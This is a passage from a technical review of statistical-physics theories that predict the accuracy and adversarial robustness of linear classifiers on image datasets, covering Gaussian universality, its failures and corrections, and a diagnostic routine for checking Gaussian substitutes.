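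Sabelli proves that the risk and similar averages deviate from these curves by an amount that shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d, over any fixed range of t and as long as the equations stay well behaved. An equivalent description is a stochastic differential equation in which the weights follow the gradient and receive Gaussian noise. Unlike an earlier approximation of this kind, it doesn't require the step size to go to zero.

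Dividing by g₁ shows how adversarial training resembles ridge regression over time. The effective learning rate is γg₁, and the effective ridge penalty is

λ_eff = g₂/g₁ = (ε² + cε/u)/(1 + cεu).

When the errors are large compared with the weights, u is small and the penalty is strong. As the fit improves, the penalty weakens and the learning rate rises. If u settles to a constant, the average weights approach the ridge solution with the final λ_eff. This solution multiplies the teacher's component along each direction by κ/(κ + λ_eff). Sabelli assumes that u settles and supports this with simulations, but does not prove it.

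For a small step size and noiseless labels, the final state depends on two critical budgets:

ε₋ = √(2/π) · √( ⟨θ²⟩/⟨θ²/κ⟩ ), ε₊ = √(π/2) · √( ⟨κ²θ²⟩/⟨κθ²⟩ ).

Least-squares adversarial training recovers the teacher exactly for attack budgets up to ε₋, partially shrinks the weights between ε₋ and ε₊, and drives them to zero from ε₊ upwards. These critical budgets are 0.80 and 1.25 for isotropic inputs, and 0.49 and 2.75 for the two-block example. In the two-block example, a budget of 0.5 therefore barely changes the least-squares solution, whereas training with the hinge loss on binary labels removed most of the weight on the low-variance block.

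The step size matters more than in ordinary training. In noiseless least squares the updates vanish at the optimum, and for isotropic inputs any constant γ below 2 works. Under attack, every example still has a nonzero worst-case error at the optimum, so the weights keep moving. Sabelli shows that no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the optimum.

One can solve the case ρ = 1, τ = 0 and ε = 1 by hand. In this case, u = 1 is a fixed point, and the final state has m = 1/2 and q = 1/(4 − 2γ). The adversarial risk settles at 0.45 for very small γ. It settles at 0.60 for γ = 0.5, which is worse than the 0.50 that zero weights would give.

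Sabelli also compares two idealised step-size schedules that both require knowing the true distribution. The Polyak step brings the weights as close as possible to the adversarial optimum, while exact line search lowers the adversarial risk as much as possible in the next step. The two perform similarly when the input variances are nearly equal. When the variances are very unequal, line search can take much smaller steps than Polyak if the remaining error lies mostly in low-variance directions. A larger attack budget reduces this difference because the effective ridge penalty makes the directions more alike.

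## Comparing predicted accuracy with image data

Almost all the comparisons so far used inputs drawn from the random model that the theory assumes. Nobody knows the distribution of real images, so researchers measure its means and covariances, either overall or class by class. They then use the theory to predict the errors for a Gaussian substitute, which is artificial Gaussian data with the same means and covariances. Gaussian universality means that replacing the images with this substitute leaves the errors unchanged in the proportional limit.

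### From images to a predicted curve

The first step is to turn each image into a vector of its pixel values, which has 784 entries for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues subtract the average image and divide by the overall standard deviation, which makes the entries of order one. Many experiments also apply a fixed feature map and train the single-layer classifier on its output. With random features, for example, the classifier receives erf(Fx), where x is the image vector, F is a random matrix and the error function erf acts on every entry. In MNIST, some pixels are black in every image, so some directions have no variance. *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues, 2022) uses feature maps partly to avoid this problem.

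The next step is to choose a binary task. The ten digits of MNIST can form an even class (+1) and an odd class (−1). Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows ten kinds of clothing and accessories, which can also form two classes.

The next step is to estimate the data's statistics. For a Gaussian mixture, these are a mean and a covariance matrix for each class, which amount to 617,008 numbers in total for images of 784 pixels. For the teacher-student model, they are a single covariance matrix and the average of y·x over all images. Solving the self-consistent equations with these statistics gives the predicted error for every training-set size n, known as the learning curve. To test the prediction, one trains classifiers on random subsets of n images and compares their average error with the curve.

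The theory takes only the means and covariances from the data. It uses the same loss and λ as the real training and has no free parameters to fit. It predicts how the error depends on n, λ and the loss, while the measured statistics determine how hard the task is.

### Why the statistics come from the full data set

The equations require the true means and covariances, and a training set with n comparable to d gives poor estimates of both. For example, if the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix is 1, but the eigenvalues of a matrix estimated from n = 4d examples range from 0.25 to 2.25. With 70,000 examples in 784 dimensions, they range from 0.80 to 1.22.

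A small sample also inflates the estimated distance between the classes. In the balanced mixture x = yμ + z, the estimate of r² tends to r² + 1/α. At r = 1 and α = 1, the averaging rule has an accuracy of 76.0%, but its formula gives 87.6% with the inflated estimate. With r² estimated from 70,000 examples in 784 dimensions, the same formula gives 76.2%.

The prediction uses the full data set, including the labels of test images and any others that the classifier never sees in training. It therefore explains a learning curve but cannot forecast one from a small sample, such as 1,000 labelled images.

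Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues found that the match on MNIST became worse when they estimated the covariances from fewer images, and they expect the method to work only when n is far below the total number of images available. In one extreme case, they used 7,000 images to distinguish the digits 8 and 9 by regression with a neural tangent kernel, which corresponds to a very wide network. The predicted error fell to zero as n approached 7,000, while the real error levelled off. With more features than images, some linear rule reproduces all 7,000 labels exactly, and the theory uses this rule as the teacher. A student with enough data would recover the rule and match all of its labels, but the rule itself mislabels some new images.

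### Logistic regression on digits and clothing

In 2021 Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues tested the Gaussian mixture, with one Gaussian per class, on MNIST (even against odd digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes against accessories). Each dataset has 70,000 images. They trained classifiers with the logistic loss on n of these images, using λ = 0.05 for MNIST and λ = 1 for Fashion-MNIST, and measured the error on the rest.

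They also trained classifiers on synthetic data drawn from the same Gaussian mixture, to help locate the cause of any disagreement. A gap between theory and synthetic data would suggest finite-dimension effects or a numerical mistake, while a gap between synthetic data and images would mean that the images' non-Gaussian properties matter. Theory, synthetic data and images agreed well on both clean error and training loss. The agreement held after a random feature map, for several ratios of features to pixels. The best λ was finite on both collections, as the theory predicts for classes with different covariances.

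The even digits form five clusters, one per digit, which a single Gaussian cannot reproduce. The match between the predictions and the image data shows that this structure has little effect on the error in this task. However, the comparison is visual, and the paper does not quantify the remaining gap. It is also unclear whether the means and covariances were estimated from the training subset or from all the images. A small subset would have exaggerated the distance between the classes, so the good match suggests that most or all of the images were used.

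### Ridge regression with the real labels

The teacher-student model requires a teacher weight vector, but image datasets contain only images and labels. In 2021, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues solved this problem for ridge regression, which combines the square loss with the squared-norm penalty. They assume a linear teacher whose score s⋆ equals the label y on every image. This teacher may use features that the student lacks. Many such teachers exist, but the theory gives the same prediction for all of them.

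The reason is that the equations contain the teacher only through ρ and through the product κθ in each direction. For a linear teacher, ρ is the average of y², which is 1. The product κθ equals √d times the component of the average of y·x along that eigenvector. If a denotes this number, the full set of equations is

V = ⟨κ/(λ + V̂κ)⟩,

m = m̂ ⟨a²/(λ + V̂κ)⟩,

q = ⟨(m̂²κa² + q̂κ²)/(λ + V̂κ)²⟩,

V̂ = m̂ = α/(1 + V),

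q̂ = α(1 + q − 2m)/(1 + V)².

The predicted mean squared error on fresh inputs is 1 + q − 2m. Every input to the calculation comes directly from the images and their labels.

The predicted squared errors closely matched the measured ones for classifiers separating even from odd MNIST digits with λ = 0.01. The classifiers used raw pixels, 1,953 random features, 1,953 features from a scattering transform (a fixed set of wavelet filters), or the kernel that random features approach as their number grows. The theory also correctly predicted the location of the interpolation peak.

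The Fashion-MNIST task was to separate clothes worn above the waist from those worn below it. The features came from a hidden layer of 2,352 units in a neural network, at four stages of its training. After 200 passes through the data, the covariance matrix of these features had a rank of only 380. For the square loss with tiny λ, the peak occurs where n reaches the number of independent features, so training the network moved the peak towards much smaller n. The network had trained on the full data set, so the low errors overstate how well its features would work on new images, but this doesn't affect the comparison between theory and experiment.

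In both experiments, the researchers measured the test error on the whole data set, including the n training images. This makes the measured error slightly too low, by at most 5% of its value when the training images make up 5% of the total.

Ridge regression is a favourable case because its weights and squared error depend on the data only through products of pairs of entries. Random matrix theory shows that, in high dimensions, the relevant averages of these products are the same for many non-Gaussian distributions as for Gaussian ones. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, have since extended such predictions to the larger datasets CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet. Earlier calculations needed the covariance of the features, whereas theirs starts from the covariance of the pixels and a polynomial decomposition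 of the labels. For kernels that do not change when the inputs are rotated, they approximate the important features by Hermite polynomials of the principal components. For example, the feature that multiplies two components with variances γ₁ and γ₂ has variance c₂γ₁γ₂, where c₂ depends on the kernel. They prove the approximation for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and find that images are often "Gaussian enough" for it to work. These predictions, too, are of squared error, not accuracy.

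### Where the linear teacher fails

The agreement does not extend to classification error. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues still trained with the square loss on MNIST, and therefore kept the same weights, but compared the signs of the scores with the labels. The predicted and measured error rates clearly disagreed.

Part of the problem would occur even with Gaussian inputs, because a linear teacher replaces the ±1 labels with a Gaussian variable of the same variance. For standard Gaussian inputs, labels from a noiseless sign teacher, and least squares without regularisation, the linear-teacher equations give the correct mean squared error of 0.73 at α = 2. However, the classification error computed from their m and q is 28.0%, while the true value is 20.6%. With unlimited data they still predict an error of 20.6%, while the true error goes to zero. The mismatch on MNIST is therefore not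 in itself evidence that the digits are non-Gaussian.

Logistic regression on real photographs also did not match the theory. The task was to separate animals from other objects in greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 1,024 pixels and λ = 0.01. The predictions were inaccurate for both the error and the training loss, and the distribution of the scores at n = 2,048 differed from the predicted one, especially in the tails. The theory did match experiments on artificial images from a generative adversarial network trained on CIFAR-10. However, a second network supplied the labels for those images, so it is unclear whether the real images or the real labels caused the failure.

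### Random labels and random teachers

Two later studies replaced the real labels to find out when a single Gaussian is enough. In 2022 Gerace and colleagues labelled each image by coin toss. No classifier can predict such labels on new images with better than 50% accuracy, so they compared training losses instead. They used MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 after random features, and Fashion-MNIST after a scattering transform. With almost no regularisation, the training loss on all three data sets followed the curve for independent standard Gaussian inputs, with both square and hinge loss. With stronger regularisation (larger λ), the Gaussian needed the covariance of each data set, and the fit was again very good.

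For the square loss, this agreement would occur with any inputs of full rank, so it gives no information about the shape of the data. By ordinary regression theory, fitting d weights to n such labels leaves an average sum of squared residuals of n − d. Dividing by 2n gives the paper's curve, ½(1 − 1/α) for α above 1.

The hinge loss is a stronger test, but clustered data can pass it too. Gerace and colleagues prove that a mixture of Gaussian clusters with a common covariance has the same training loss as a single Gaussian. Their labels are independent of the clusters, so the positions of the centres don't affect the loss. Even when they constructed a mixture with very different covariances, the loss deviated only slightly from the single-Gaussian value.

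In 2023, Pesce and colleagues extended the comparison to labels that a classifier can learn. They drew a teacher's weights at random, independently of the data, and used its noisy scores to relabel MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10. After they mapped the images to 2,000 random features, a single Gaussian model of those features predicted the training loss and test error for both ridge regression and logistic classification. With vanishing regularisation, even a Gaussian with uncorrelated entries was enough.

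Without random features, the training error of ridge regression still followed the Gaussian curve, but the test error clearly deviated from it. This happened on raw CIFAR-10 pixels, on scattering features and on a set of orthogonal projections. Pesce and colleagues suspect that the clusters in these data have different covariances and that random features make them more alike.

Such differences may not appear in the training error. Suppose half the images have variance 1.8 in every direction and the other half 0.2, as if they differed in contrast. The overall covariance is then the same as for standard Gaussian inputs. For least squares at α = 2 with label noise of variance τ², the training error is 0.5τ² in both cases, but the test error is 2τ² for the Gaussian inputs and 2.67τ² for the images.

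### When labels follow the clusters

In high dimensions, a randomly drawn teacher is almost perpendicular to the lines between cluster centres. Real labels are related to the clusters, because the digit in an image determines both its cluster and its label. To study this case, Pesce and colleagues solved ridge regression for two clusters centred at μ and −μ and gradually turned the teacher towards μ. Even a small correlation between the teacher and μ made the errors differ from those of a single Gaussian. Logistic classification showed the same effect in simulations at d = 500.

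One example has r = 2, α = 1.2, λ = 0.7 and noiseless real-valued labels from a teacher with ρ = 1 that points along μ. The mean squared error is 0.175, but a standard Gaussian substitute gives 0.316. When α is above 1, the difference disappears as λ goes to zero.

This result seems to contradict the success of ridge regression with the real labels of MNIST. Pesce and colleagues explain it by noting that a teacher fitted to reproduce every label can be nearly uncorrelated with the clusters. A simpler explanation, based on the formulas, may be that the single Gaussian in their comparison uses only the covariance within each cluster and omits the spread between the two centres. Including this spread raises the variance along μ from 1 to 5 and changes the predicted error to 0.175. The two formulas then agree for every α, λ and teacher direction. A single Gaussian whose covariance is computed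 from the full data set includes the spread automatically.

This remedy does not work for logistic classification, because a single Gaussian puts too many inputs near the teacher's boundary even when its variance along μ is correct. One Gaussian per class is therefore the more natural substitute for predicting accuracy with real labels, although it can also fail when the clusters are not Gaussian.

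### A matching curve and Gaussian images

A Gaussian model can predict a classifier's error correctly even when neither the images nor the classifier's scores are Gaussian. Yaakoubi and colleagues use "performance universality" for correct prediction of the error and "score universality" for Gaussian scores. In their 2026 simulation, each input entry has a distribution with two peaks. With the square loss, a Gaussian substitute for these inputs predicts the error correctly, although the classifier's scores are visibly non-Gaussian. When they replace part of the square loss with the absolute error, the substitute no longer predicts the error correctly.

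Conversely, a Gaussian substitute can give the right weights but the wrong error. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) describes a result by other researchers for the square loss. They found that a classifier trained on certain non-Gaussian clusters was statistically indistinguishable from one trained on the matching Gaussian mixture, but its error on the non-Gaussian clusters differed from its error on the Gaussian ones. A match therefore supports the Gaussian substitute only for the loss, labels and error measure tested.

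### Predicting the accuracy of a deep network's last layer

A deep network usually ends in a single-layer classifier, which computes one score per class from the features of the earlier layers. In *Perceptron Theory for Predicting the Accuracy of Neural Networks*, Kleyko, Rosato and colleagues (2020) predicted the accuracy of trained networks from the means and covariances of these scores. They measured these statistics instead of solving equations for them. Their approach therefore tests only the final step of the mean-field calculation, from Gaussian scores to an error rate, and does not predict how accuracy depends on n.

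Suppose the images of class i produce scores with means μⱼ and standard deviations σⱼ. If the scores are Gaussian and independent, the accuracy on this class is

∫ N(x − μᵢ; σᵢ²) Πⱼ Φ((x − μⱼ)/σⱼ) dx,

where N is the Gaussian density with mean zero and the product runs over all the other classes. The integral adds up the chances that the correct score is x and all the others are lower. A more accurate version allows for correlated scores but has no simple formula for many classes.

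Correlations between class scores can change the accuracy considerably. For example, two classes might have scores with variance 1 and means that differ by 1. If the scores are independent, the accuracy is 76.0%. If they have a correlation of 0.5, their difference varies less and the accuracy is 84.1%.

Kleyko and colleagues applied the method to 15 networks, from AlexNet to NASNet-Large, that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured accuracy across the networks.

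| Assumption about the scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gaussian and independent | 0.933 |
| independent, with distributions estimated from the data | 0.940 |
| Gaussian with measured covariances | 0.98 |
| Gaussian and independent, corrected using smaller tasks | 0.998 |

Predictions can correlate strongly with measured accuracies and still have large errors. Under independence, the predicted accuracy of the network ShuffleNet was 52%, but the measured accuracy was 65%. Dropping the Gaussian assumption barely helped, but including the covariances made the predictions only slightly too high, by about the same amount for each network. The correction in the last row removed most of the error, but it requires measuring each network's accuracy on tasks with fewer classes.

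The statistics apparently came from the same 50,000 validation images used to measure the accuracy, with 50 images per class. Fifty images give only a rough estimate of the covariances of 1,000 scores, since the estimated matrix has a rank of at most 49. Anyone who has these scores and labels could find the accuracy without the theory, by counting the mistakes. The result is valuable because it shows that means and covariances contain most of the information needed to compare the networks.

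Score statistics from the training data predicted accuracy much less well than those from the test data. Kleyko and colleagues also trained ridge-regression classifiers on random features for 121 smaller data sets. The correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.966 with test statistics, but only 0.466 with training statistics. For classifiers that used class averages as weights, the correlations were 0.903 and 0.790. Mean-field theory explains this gap. Training moves each example's score from ω to P(y, ω), so the training scores look too favourable, especially when the classifier has fitted the labels closely.

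## Finding and correcting failures of the Gaussian substitute

A Gaussian substitute can predict a classifier's errors on images because the score is a sum over many pixels, which often makes it close to Gaussian. When a substitute fails, the first thing to examine is therefore the score's distribution.

### The condition on the score

Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023) made this precise in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models*. They consider data that fall into a fixed number of clusters and replace each cluster with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. The label may depend on the cluster, on a few weighted sums of the inputs and on noise. In the proportional limit, the substitute gives the right training loss if, within each cluster, the score w·x/√d has almost the same distribution for real and substitute inputs. Under further technical assumptions,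 it also gives the right test error. The clusters can be the classes themselves or finer groups, such as the ten digits in an even-against-odd task.

A weight vector picked at random meets this condition easily. Excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable. If 784 independent uniform pixels contribute equally to the score, its excess kurtosis is −1.2/784, or about −0.0015. If a single uniform pixel supplies half of the score's variance, that pixel alone contributes −0.3, and spreading the other half over more pixels doesn't reduce its contribution.

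Training favours weight directions along which the classes differ, so the weights are not random. If the inputs are non-Gaussian along such a direction, so is the score. Dandi and colleagues therefore require the condition to hold for every weight vector that training could produce. The trained weights also depend on the training examples, so a central limit theorem for fixed weights does not apply to the scores of those examples. They instead gradually replace the real data with Gaussian data and show that the minimum training loss stays the same throughout.

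They prove the condition for Gaussian clusters passed through random features, as long as no single feature has a large weight. They also tested a case they had not proved, using images generated by a network trained on Fashion-MNIST rather than the photographs themselves. They mapped these images to 1,176 random features and sorted them into odd and even classes. A mixture of ten Gaussians, one per type of garment, gave almost the same training and test errors as the generated images, for both logistic and ridge regression.

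### Factors that carry the label

Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, object that nobody can verify this condition from the data distribution alone, because it depends on where training leaves the weights. They solved a model in which the data distribution does settle the matter. In a linear factor mixture, the input is a sum of factors times fixed vectors vₖ:

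x = Σ zₖvₖ, with zₖ = aₖy + eₖ.

The eₖ are independent noise variables with mean 0, variance 1 and a symmetric distribution. A few factors depend on the label (aₖ > 0), and the rest are pure noise (aₖ = 0). If every eₖ is Gaussian, the model is the Gaussian mixture x = yμ + z with μ = Σ aₖvₖ.

For a fresh input, the score then behaves like

s = ym + σg + Σ ψₖeₖ,

where the sum runs over the label-carrying factors only, ψₖ is the weight that the classifier effectively gives to factor k, and g is a standard Gaussian variable. All the noise factors together make up the term σg. The classifier's weights on them are small and random, so their sum is Gaussian for almost any distribution of the individual factors (Mai and Liao need bounded fourth moments). The weights on the label-carrying factors do not shrink as d grows, and nothing averages out the shape of their noise. The score matches that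 of the Gaussian mixture only if these few eₖ are Gaussian.

In the paper's simulations with d = 200, n = 600 and one label-carrying factor with a₁ = √2, the scores within each class stayed Gaussian when all the noise factors were uniform, but not when the label-carrying factor had uniform noise and everything else was Gaussian.

The gap in accuracy can be large. Let e₁ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, another case that Mai and Liao simulated. For class +1, z₁ is then either 2.41 or 0.41, so its sign always gives the correct label. In the Gaussian substitute, the classes overlap, and even the best classifier has an error of 7.9%. The averaging rule again allows a calculation by hand. If the vₖ are perpendicular and have length 1, its weight on z₁ tends to √2 and its other weights add Gaussian noise with variance 1/α to the score, which gives

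accuracy = ½Φ( √(2α)(√2 + 1) ) + ½Φ( √(2α)(√2 − 1) ).

| | α = 0.5 | α = 2 | α = 10 | unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued factor | 82.6% | 89.8% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Gaussian substitute | 84.1% | 89.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

The substitute's predicted accuracy is slightly too high for small training sets and much too low for large ones. Near α = 2 it is almost exactly right, even though the scores there have two peaks in each class, so a match at one training-set size is weak evidence for the substitute. Mai and Liao state that the accuracies agree if and only if the label-carrying factors are Gaussian. However, their proof of necessity concerns the distribution of the score. Even when the score distributions differ, the accuracies can match at a training-set size where the two accuracy curves cross.

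### What the square loss cannot use

The averaging rule gives the same weights on both kinds of data, so the results in the table differ only because those weights perform differently on each. As mentioned earlier for non-Gaussian clusters, Mai and Liao prove that the square loss also gives the same weights on both in the limit, at every λ.

The reason lies in the pull f that each training example exerts. In a factor mixture, the average trained weights contain an additional component along each label-carrying vₖ. In the notation of the self-consistent equations, its strength before regularisation is

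χₖ = α E[f eₖ] + V̂ψₖ.

For the square loss, the pull f = (y − ω)/(1 + V) is linear in ω. Because eₖ has variance 1 and is independent of the other terms, E[f eₖ] = −ψₖ/(1 + V). Since V̂ = α/(1 + V), the two terms cancel for every distribution of eₖ. The remaining equations involve only averages of yf and f², which depend only on means and variances. For the logistic loss, the pull is nonlinear in ω, so these averages depend on the whole distribution of eₖ. The two terms still cancel when eₖ is Gaussian, but in general χₖ is not zero.

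The additional component can improve accuracy. Mai and Liao simulated two label-carrying factors with a₁ = 1.5 and a₂ = 0.5, where e₁ = ±1 and e₂ is Gaussian. The errors for this setup can be calculated in the limit of unlimited data and negligible λ. The square loss weights the factors 3 to 1, as it would for Gaussian data, and gives an error of 1.1%. The logistic loss puts more and more weight on the first factor, which determines the label by itself, so its error tends to zero. On the Gaussian substitute, both losses weight the factors 3 to 1 and give an error of 5.7%.

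The simulations with d = 200 and n = 800 agree with this. With the best λ for each loss, logistic regression beat least squares on the factor mixture but not on the Gaussian substitute. So the fact that the square loss is optimal for balanced Gaussian mixtures is no reason to prefer it on real data.

### Two pairs of garments

Mai and Liao then trained classifiers on 512 Fashion-MNIST images, using two pairs of classes. They used the first two principal components of the images as proxies for the label-carrying factors. These components had strongly asymmetric distributions for coats and sandals, but were much closer to Gaussian for dresses and sneakers. The substitute had one Gaussian per class, whose mean and covariance they estimated from all available images of that class.

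On coats and sandals, accuracy on real images differed clearly from accuracy on the Gaussian substitute for all three losses tested (square, logistic and squared hinge). A classifier trained on the substitute still did practically as well on real images as one trained on real images when it used the square loss, but it did worse with the other two. The square loss also gave lower accuracy than the logistic and squared hinge losses. On dresses and sneakers, the accuracies on images and on the substitute agreed much more closely, and the choice of loss made little difference.

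The results agree with the theory in both cases, even though the images violate some of its assumptions. The theorem requires symmetric noise and the same covariance in both classes, and the images of coats and sandals have neither. Principal components are also only a rough guide to the factors that carry the label, because they are the directions of largest variance and the label may depend on a direction with little variance. Still, the tests show how much the success of using one Gaussian per class depends on the task, since this approach had worked on Fashion-MNIST when the task was to separate clothes from accessories.

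### A corrected law for the score

Real images need not have the form of a linear factor mixture. Yaakoubi and colleagues derived a law for the score that covers more general inputs. Besides performance universality and score universality, they define "minimizer universality", which means that the trained weights vary across training sets like a Gaussian vector.

This third property is plausible far more often than the other two. At the minimum of the training loss, λw equals Σ fᵢxᵢ/√d, a sum of many weakly dependent terms, so one expects a central limit theorem for the weights even if no single image is Gaussian. Let w̄ be the average of the trained weights over training sets. The score of a fresh input then splits into w̄·x/√d and a contribution from the fluctuation w − w̄. The fluctuation is Gaussian, and in high dimensions its contribution has nearly the same variance η² for every input.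 Hence

s ≈ w̄·x/√d + ηg,

with g a standard Gaussian variable independent of x. The score is Gaussian exactly when the projection of the inputs on the mean weights is. The mean weights satisfy, for the ridge penalty and in the notation used here,

λw̄ = α√d E[f(y, ω)x], with ω = w̄·x/√d + ηg.

The equations for V, V̂ and q̂ keep their earlier form, and η² = q̂⟨κ²/(λ + V̂κ)²⟩. The averages are now over the actual inputs instead of a Gaussian pair, so in practice one can compute them from a large collection of images. The drawback is that a vector of d unknowns replaces the overlap m. For a linear factor mixture, the system reduces to Mai and Liao's equations.

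The law also narrows down the possible sources of a failure. Suppose the inputs consist of a structured part confined to a few directions plus independent Gaussian noise, and only the structured part is related to the label. Then any non-Gaussian shape in the score comes from the structured part. The mean weights need not lie in those directions, however, because training tilts them away from directions with large noise.

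Two steps in this derivation lack a full proof. The equations for w̄ and η rely on the conjectured extension of the min-max theorem to non-Gaussian inputs, and the law for the score also assumes that the weights fluctuate like a Gaussian vector. Louart (2026), in *A Central Limit Theorem for Regularized M-Estimators*, has since proved the second step for some losses. He shows that any fixed weighted sum of the trained weights becomes Gaussian in the proportional limit if its variance does not vanish on the natural scale. His proof requires quadratic regularisation and a loss whose second derivative stays between two positive constants. The square loss meets this condition, but the logistic loss doesn't because its second derivative approaches zero for large scores. Adding a small quadratic term to the logistic loss would fix this.

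Louart's bound on the distance to a Gaussian is proportional to (log n)¹³/√n, which is about 3 × 10¹⁰ at n = 10,000. The theorem therefore establishes what happens in the limit but gives no useful guarantee at practical sizes. It also does not determine the mean weights or η, whose values still depend on the conjecture.

A test on images is more informative for practical purposes. Yaakoubi and colleagues used raw MNIST pixels, with the digits 3 and 6 as one class and 4 and 7 as the other. The scores were distinctly non-Gaussian, and the corrected distribution closely matched their histogram. The corrected theory also tracked the measured performance. Assuming a Gaussian score with the right mean and variance gave the wrong performance, as did replacing the images with Gaussian data that had the same mean and covariance.

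This is a counterexample to the Gaussian substitute on the same images that gave good agreement in the even-against-odd task. However, the paper compares the results only visually and does not report the size of the errors. Each class also merges two digits, which makes two peaks in the score distribution likely. The paper describes the substitute only as Gaussian with matching moments, so one Gaussian per digit might have been enough.

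### Inputs with a random scale

The corrected law assumes that the fluctuation of the weights affects all inputs about equally. This fails if some inputs are much larger than others. Consider the mixture

x = yμ + Sz,

where z is standard Gaussian noise and S is a random scale, drawn once per input, with an average square of 1. All the entries of an input share the same S, so summing over them does not average it out. The noise in the score is Gaussian for a given S, but overall it is a blend of narrow and wide Gaussians.

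For the averaging rule, the Gaussian substitute can predict an accuracy that is too high or too low. The rule's weights depend on S only through the average of S², so they are as good as for Gaussian data. At r = 2 and α = 1, the rule's accuracy on Gaussian data is 96.3%. If S² is 1.8 for half the inputs and 0.2 for the other half, as in the earlier example of images with unequal contrast, the accuracy is 95.4%. If Sz instead follows a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, the accuracy is 97.3%. It is higher in this case because heavy tails at a fixed variance mean a few very large deviations and many small ones, and the small ones affect the accuracy more here.

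*Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo, 2023) uses the replica method to solve the classification of such mixtures, including power-law tails so heavy that the inputs have no finite covariance. In that case there is no Gaussian substitute to compare with, and the averaging rule's accuracy tends to 50% as d grows because a few huge examples dominate the average. Training with the square loss and a finite λ is less fragile because it gives noisier examples less influence, as it did for classes with unequal noise.

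The remedy is to treat the scale S as a hidden cluster label. Mai and Liao point out that the central limit theorem for the score can still hold conditional on S. If S reflects contrast, rescaling every image to the same contrast before estimating the covariances should make the Gaussian substitute more accurate.

### When the number of features grows like d²

Even with exactly Gaussian inputs, the substitute can fail after a feature map. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* studies random features when the number of features and the number of examples are both proportional to d², instead of d. Suppose the label depends on the input only through u·x, for some vector u of length 1. With a number of features proportional to d, a classifier can pick up only the linear part of this dependence, and the rest acts as Gaussian noise. With d² features it can also represent products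 of pairs of inputs, including the square of u·x. The score then contains a multiple of

((u·x)² − 1)/√2.

This term has mean 0 and variance 1, but it is positive for only 31.7% of inputs, whereas a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance is positive for half of them. The weights have aligned with a non-Gaussian direction, as in a linear factor mixture, but here the feature map created that direction.

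The experiments used d = 50 and 1,250 examples, with two responses chosen so that the Gaussian substitute makes identical predictions for both. One was a polynomial of u·x, and the other was a random polynomial of all the inputs, whose many terms add up to something nearly Gaussian. For the random polynomial, the substitute correctly predicted the test error whether training used square or hinge loss, and whether testing used squared or classification error. For the polynomial of u·x, it was correct only when both training and testing used the square loss.

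To correct the prediction, one keeps u·x and its square as explicit non-Gaussian features and replaces only the remainder with a Gaussian. The paper proves that this hybrid gives the right training and test errors for a large class of losses and responses. The hybrid is still simple enough for the usual min-max analysis.

For MNIST, d² is 614,656, far more than the roughly 2,000 random features in the successful image tests. That may explain why those tests showed no such failure. But images vary mostly along a few dozen directions, and if that smaller number is the relevant dimension, 2,000 features may not be safely within the linear regime.

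### A diagnostic routine

These results suggest a way to check a Gaussian substitute on a new dataset before relying on it. The first step is to train the classifier and plot its scores on held-out images, separately for each class. Pooled scores are a poor test because they have two humps even for a perfect Gaussian mixture. Training images are also unsuitable because training has already shifted their scores.

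One can check the Gaussian substitute for each class by comparing the histogram with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, and the error that this Gaussian implies with the number of mistakes counted. Clean error depends only on how much of the distribution lies beyond zero, so a misshapen peak far from the boundary can be harmless. An attack moves the threshold, which can make the same peak matter. Several bumps suggest hidden clusters, such as two digits in one class. A sharp peak with long tails suggests a random scale.

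The next step is to estimate the class means and covariances from all available images, draw Gaussian data with these statistics, and train a second classifier on this data with the same loss, n and λ. Simulating the substitute instead of solving the equations keeps finite-size effects out of the comparisons below. The first comparison is between the image-trained classifier's accuracy on images and the substitute-trained classifier's accuracy on substitute data. The second is between the two classifiers' accuracies on the same real images.

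| Accuracy on images and on substitute data | Both classifiers tested on images | What needs correcting |
|---|---|---|
| agree | agree | nothing, for this task and loss |
| differ | agree | only the step from scores to errors |
| differ | differ | the self-consistent equations as well |

Both comparisons need to be repeated at several values of n, since the curves can cross, and averaged over several training sets. With 10,000 test inputs of each kind and accuracies near 90%, sampling noise alone can make two measured accuracies differ by 0.8 percentage points.

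The final check is to repeat everything with the square loss and the logistic loss, using the best λ for each. If logistic regression does better than the square loss on the images but not on the substitute, it is probably using structure that the means and covariances miss. The square loss will typically fall in the middle row of the table, where the correction takes little computation. The substitute already gives the right weights, so one can average them over many simulated training sets to obtain w̄, project the real images on w̄, and add Gaussian noise of variance η². The corrected error is the share of images that end up on the wrong side of zero.

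In the bottom row, a finer substitute with one Gaussian per digit or per level of contrast is worth trying first. If that also fails, the only remaining option is to solve the corrected equations with averages over the images themselves.

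## Comparing predicted robustness with image data

A Gaussian substitute for the image data can predict the clean error correctly and still mispredict the adversarial error. An attack raises the margin required for correct classification from zero to D, so the adversarial error also depends on how many images have margins between zero and D.

### What a fair test needs

In a single-layer classifier, the worst perturbation lowers every margin ys by the same amount, D = ε‖w‖∗/√d, so an image stays correctly classified under all allowed perturbations exactly when its margin exceeds D. Sorting the margins of the test images once therefore gives the adversarial accuracy at every ε. Any disagreement with the prediction must then come from sampling noise, finite dimension or the model of the data.

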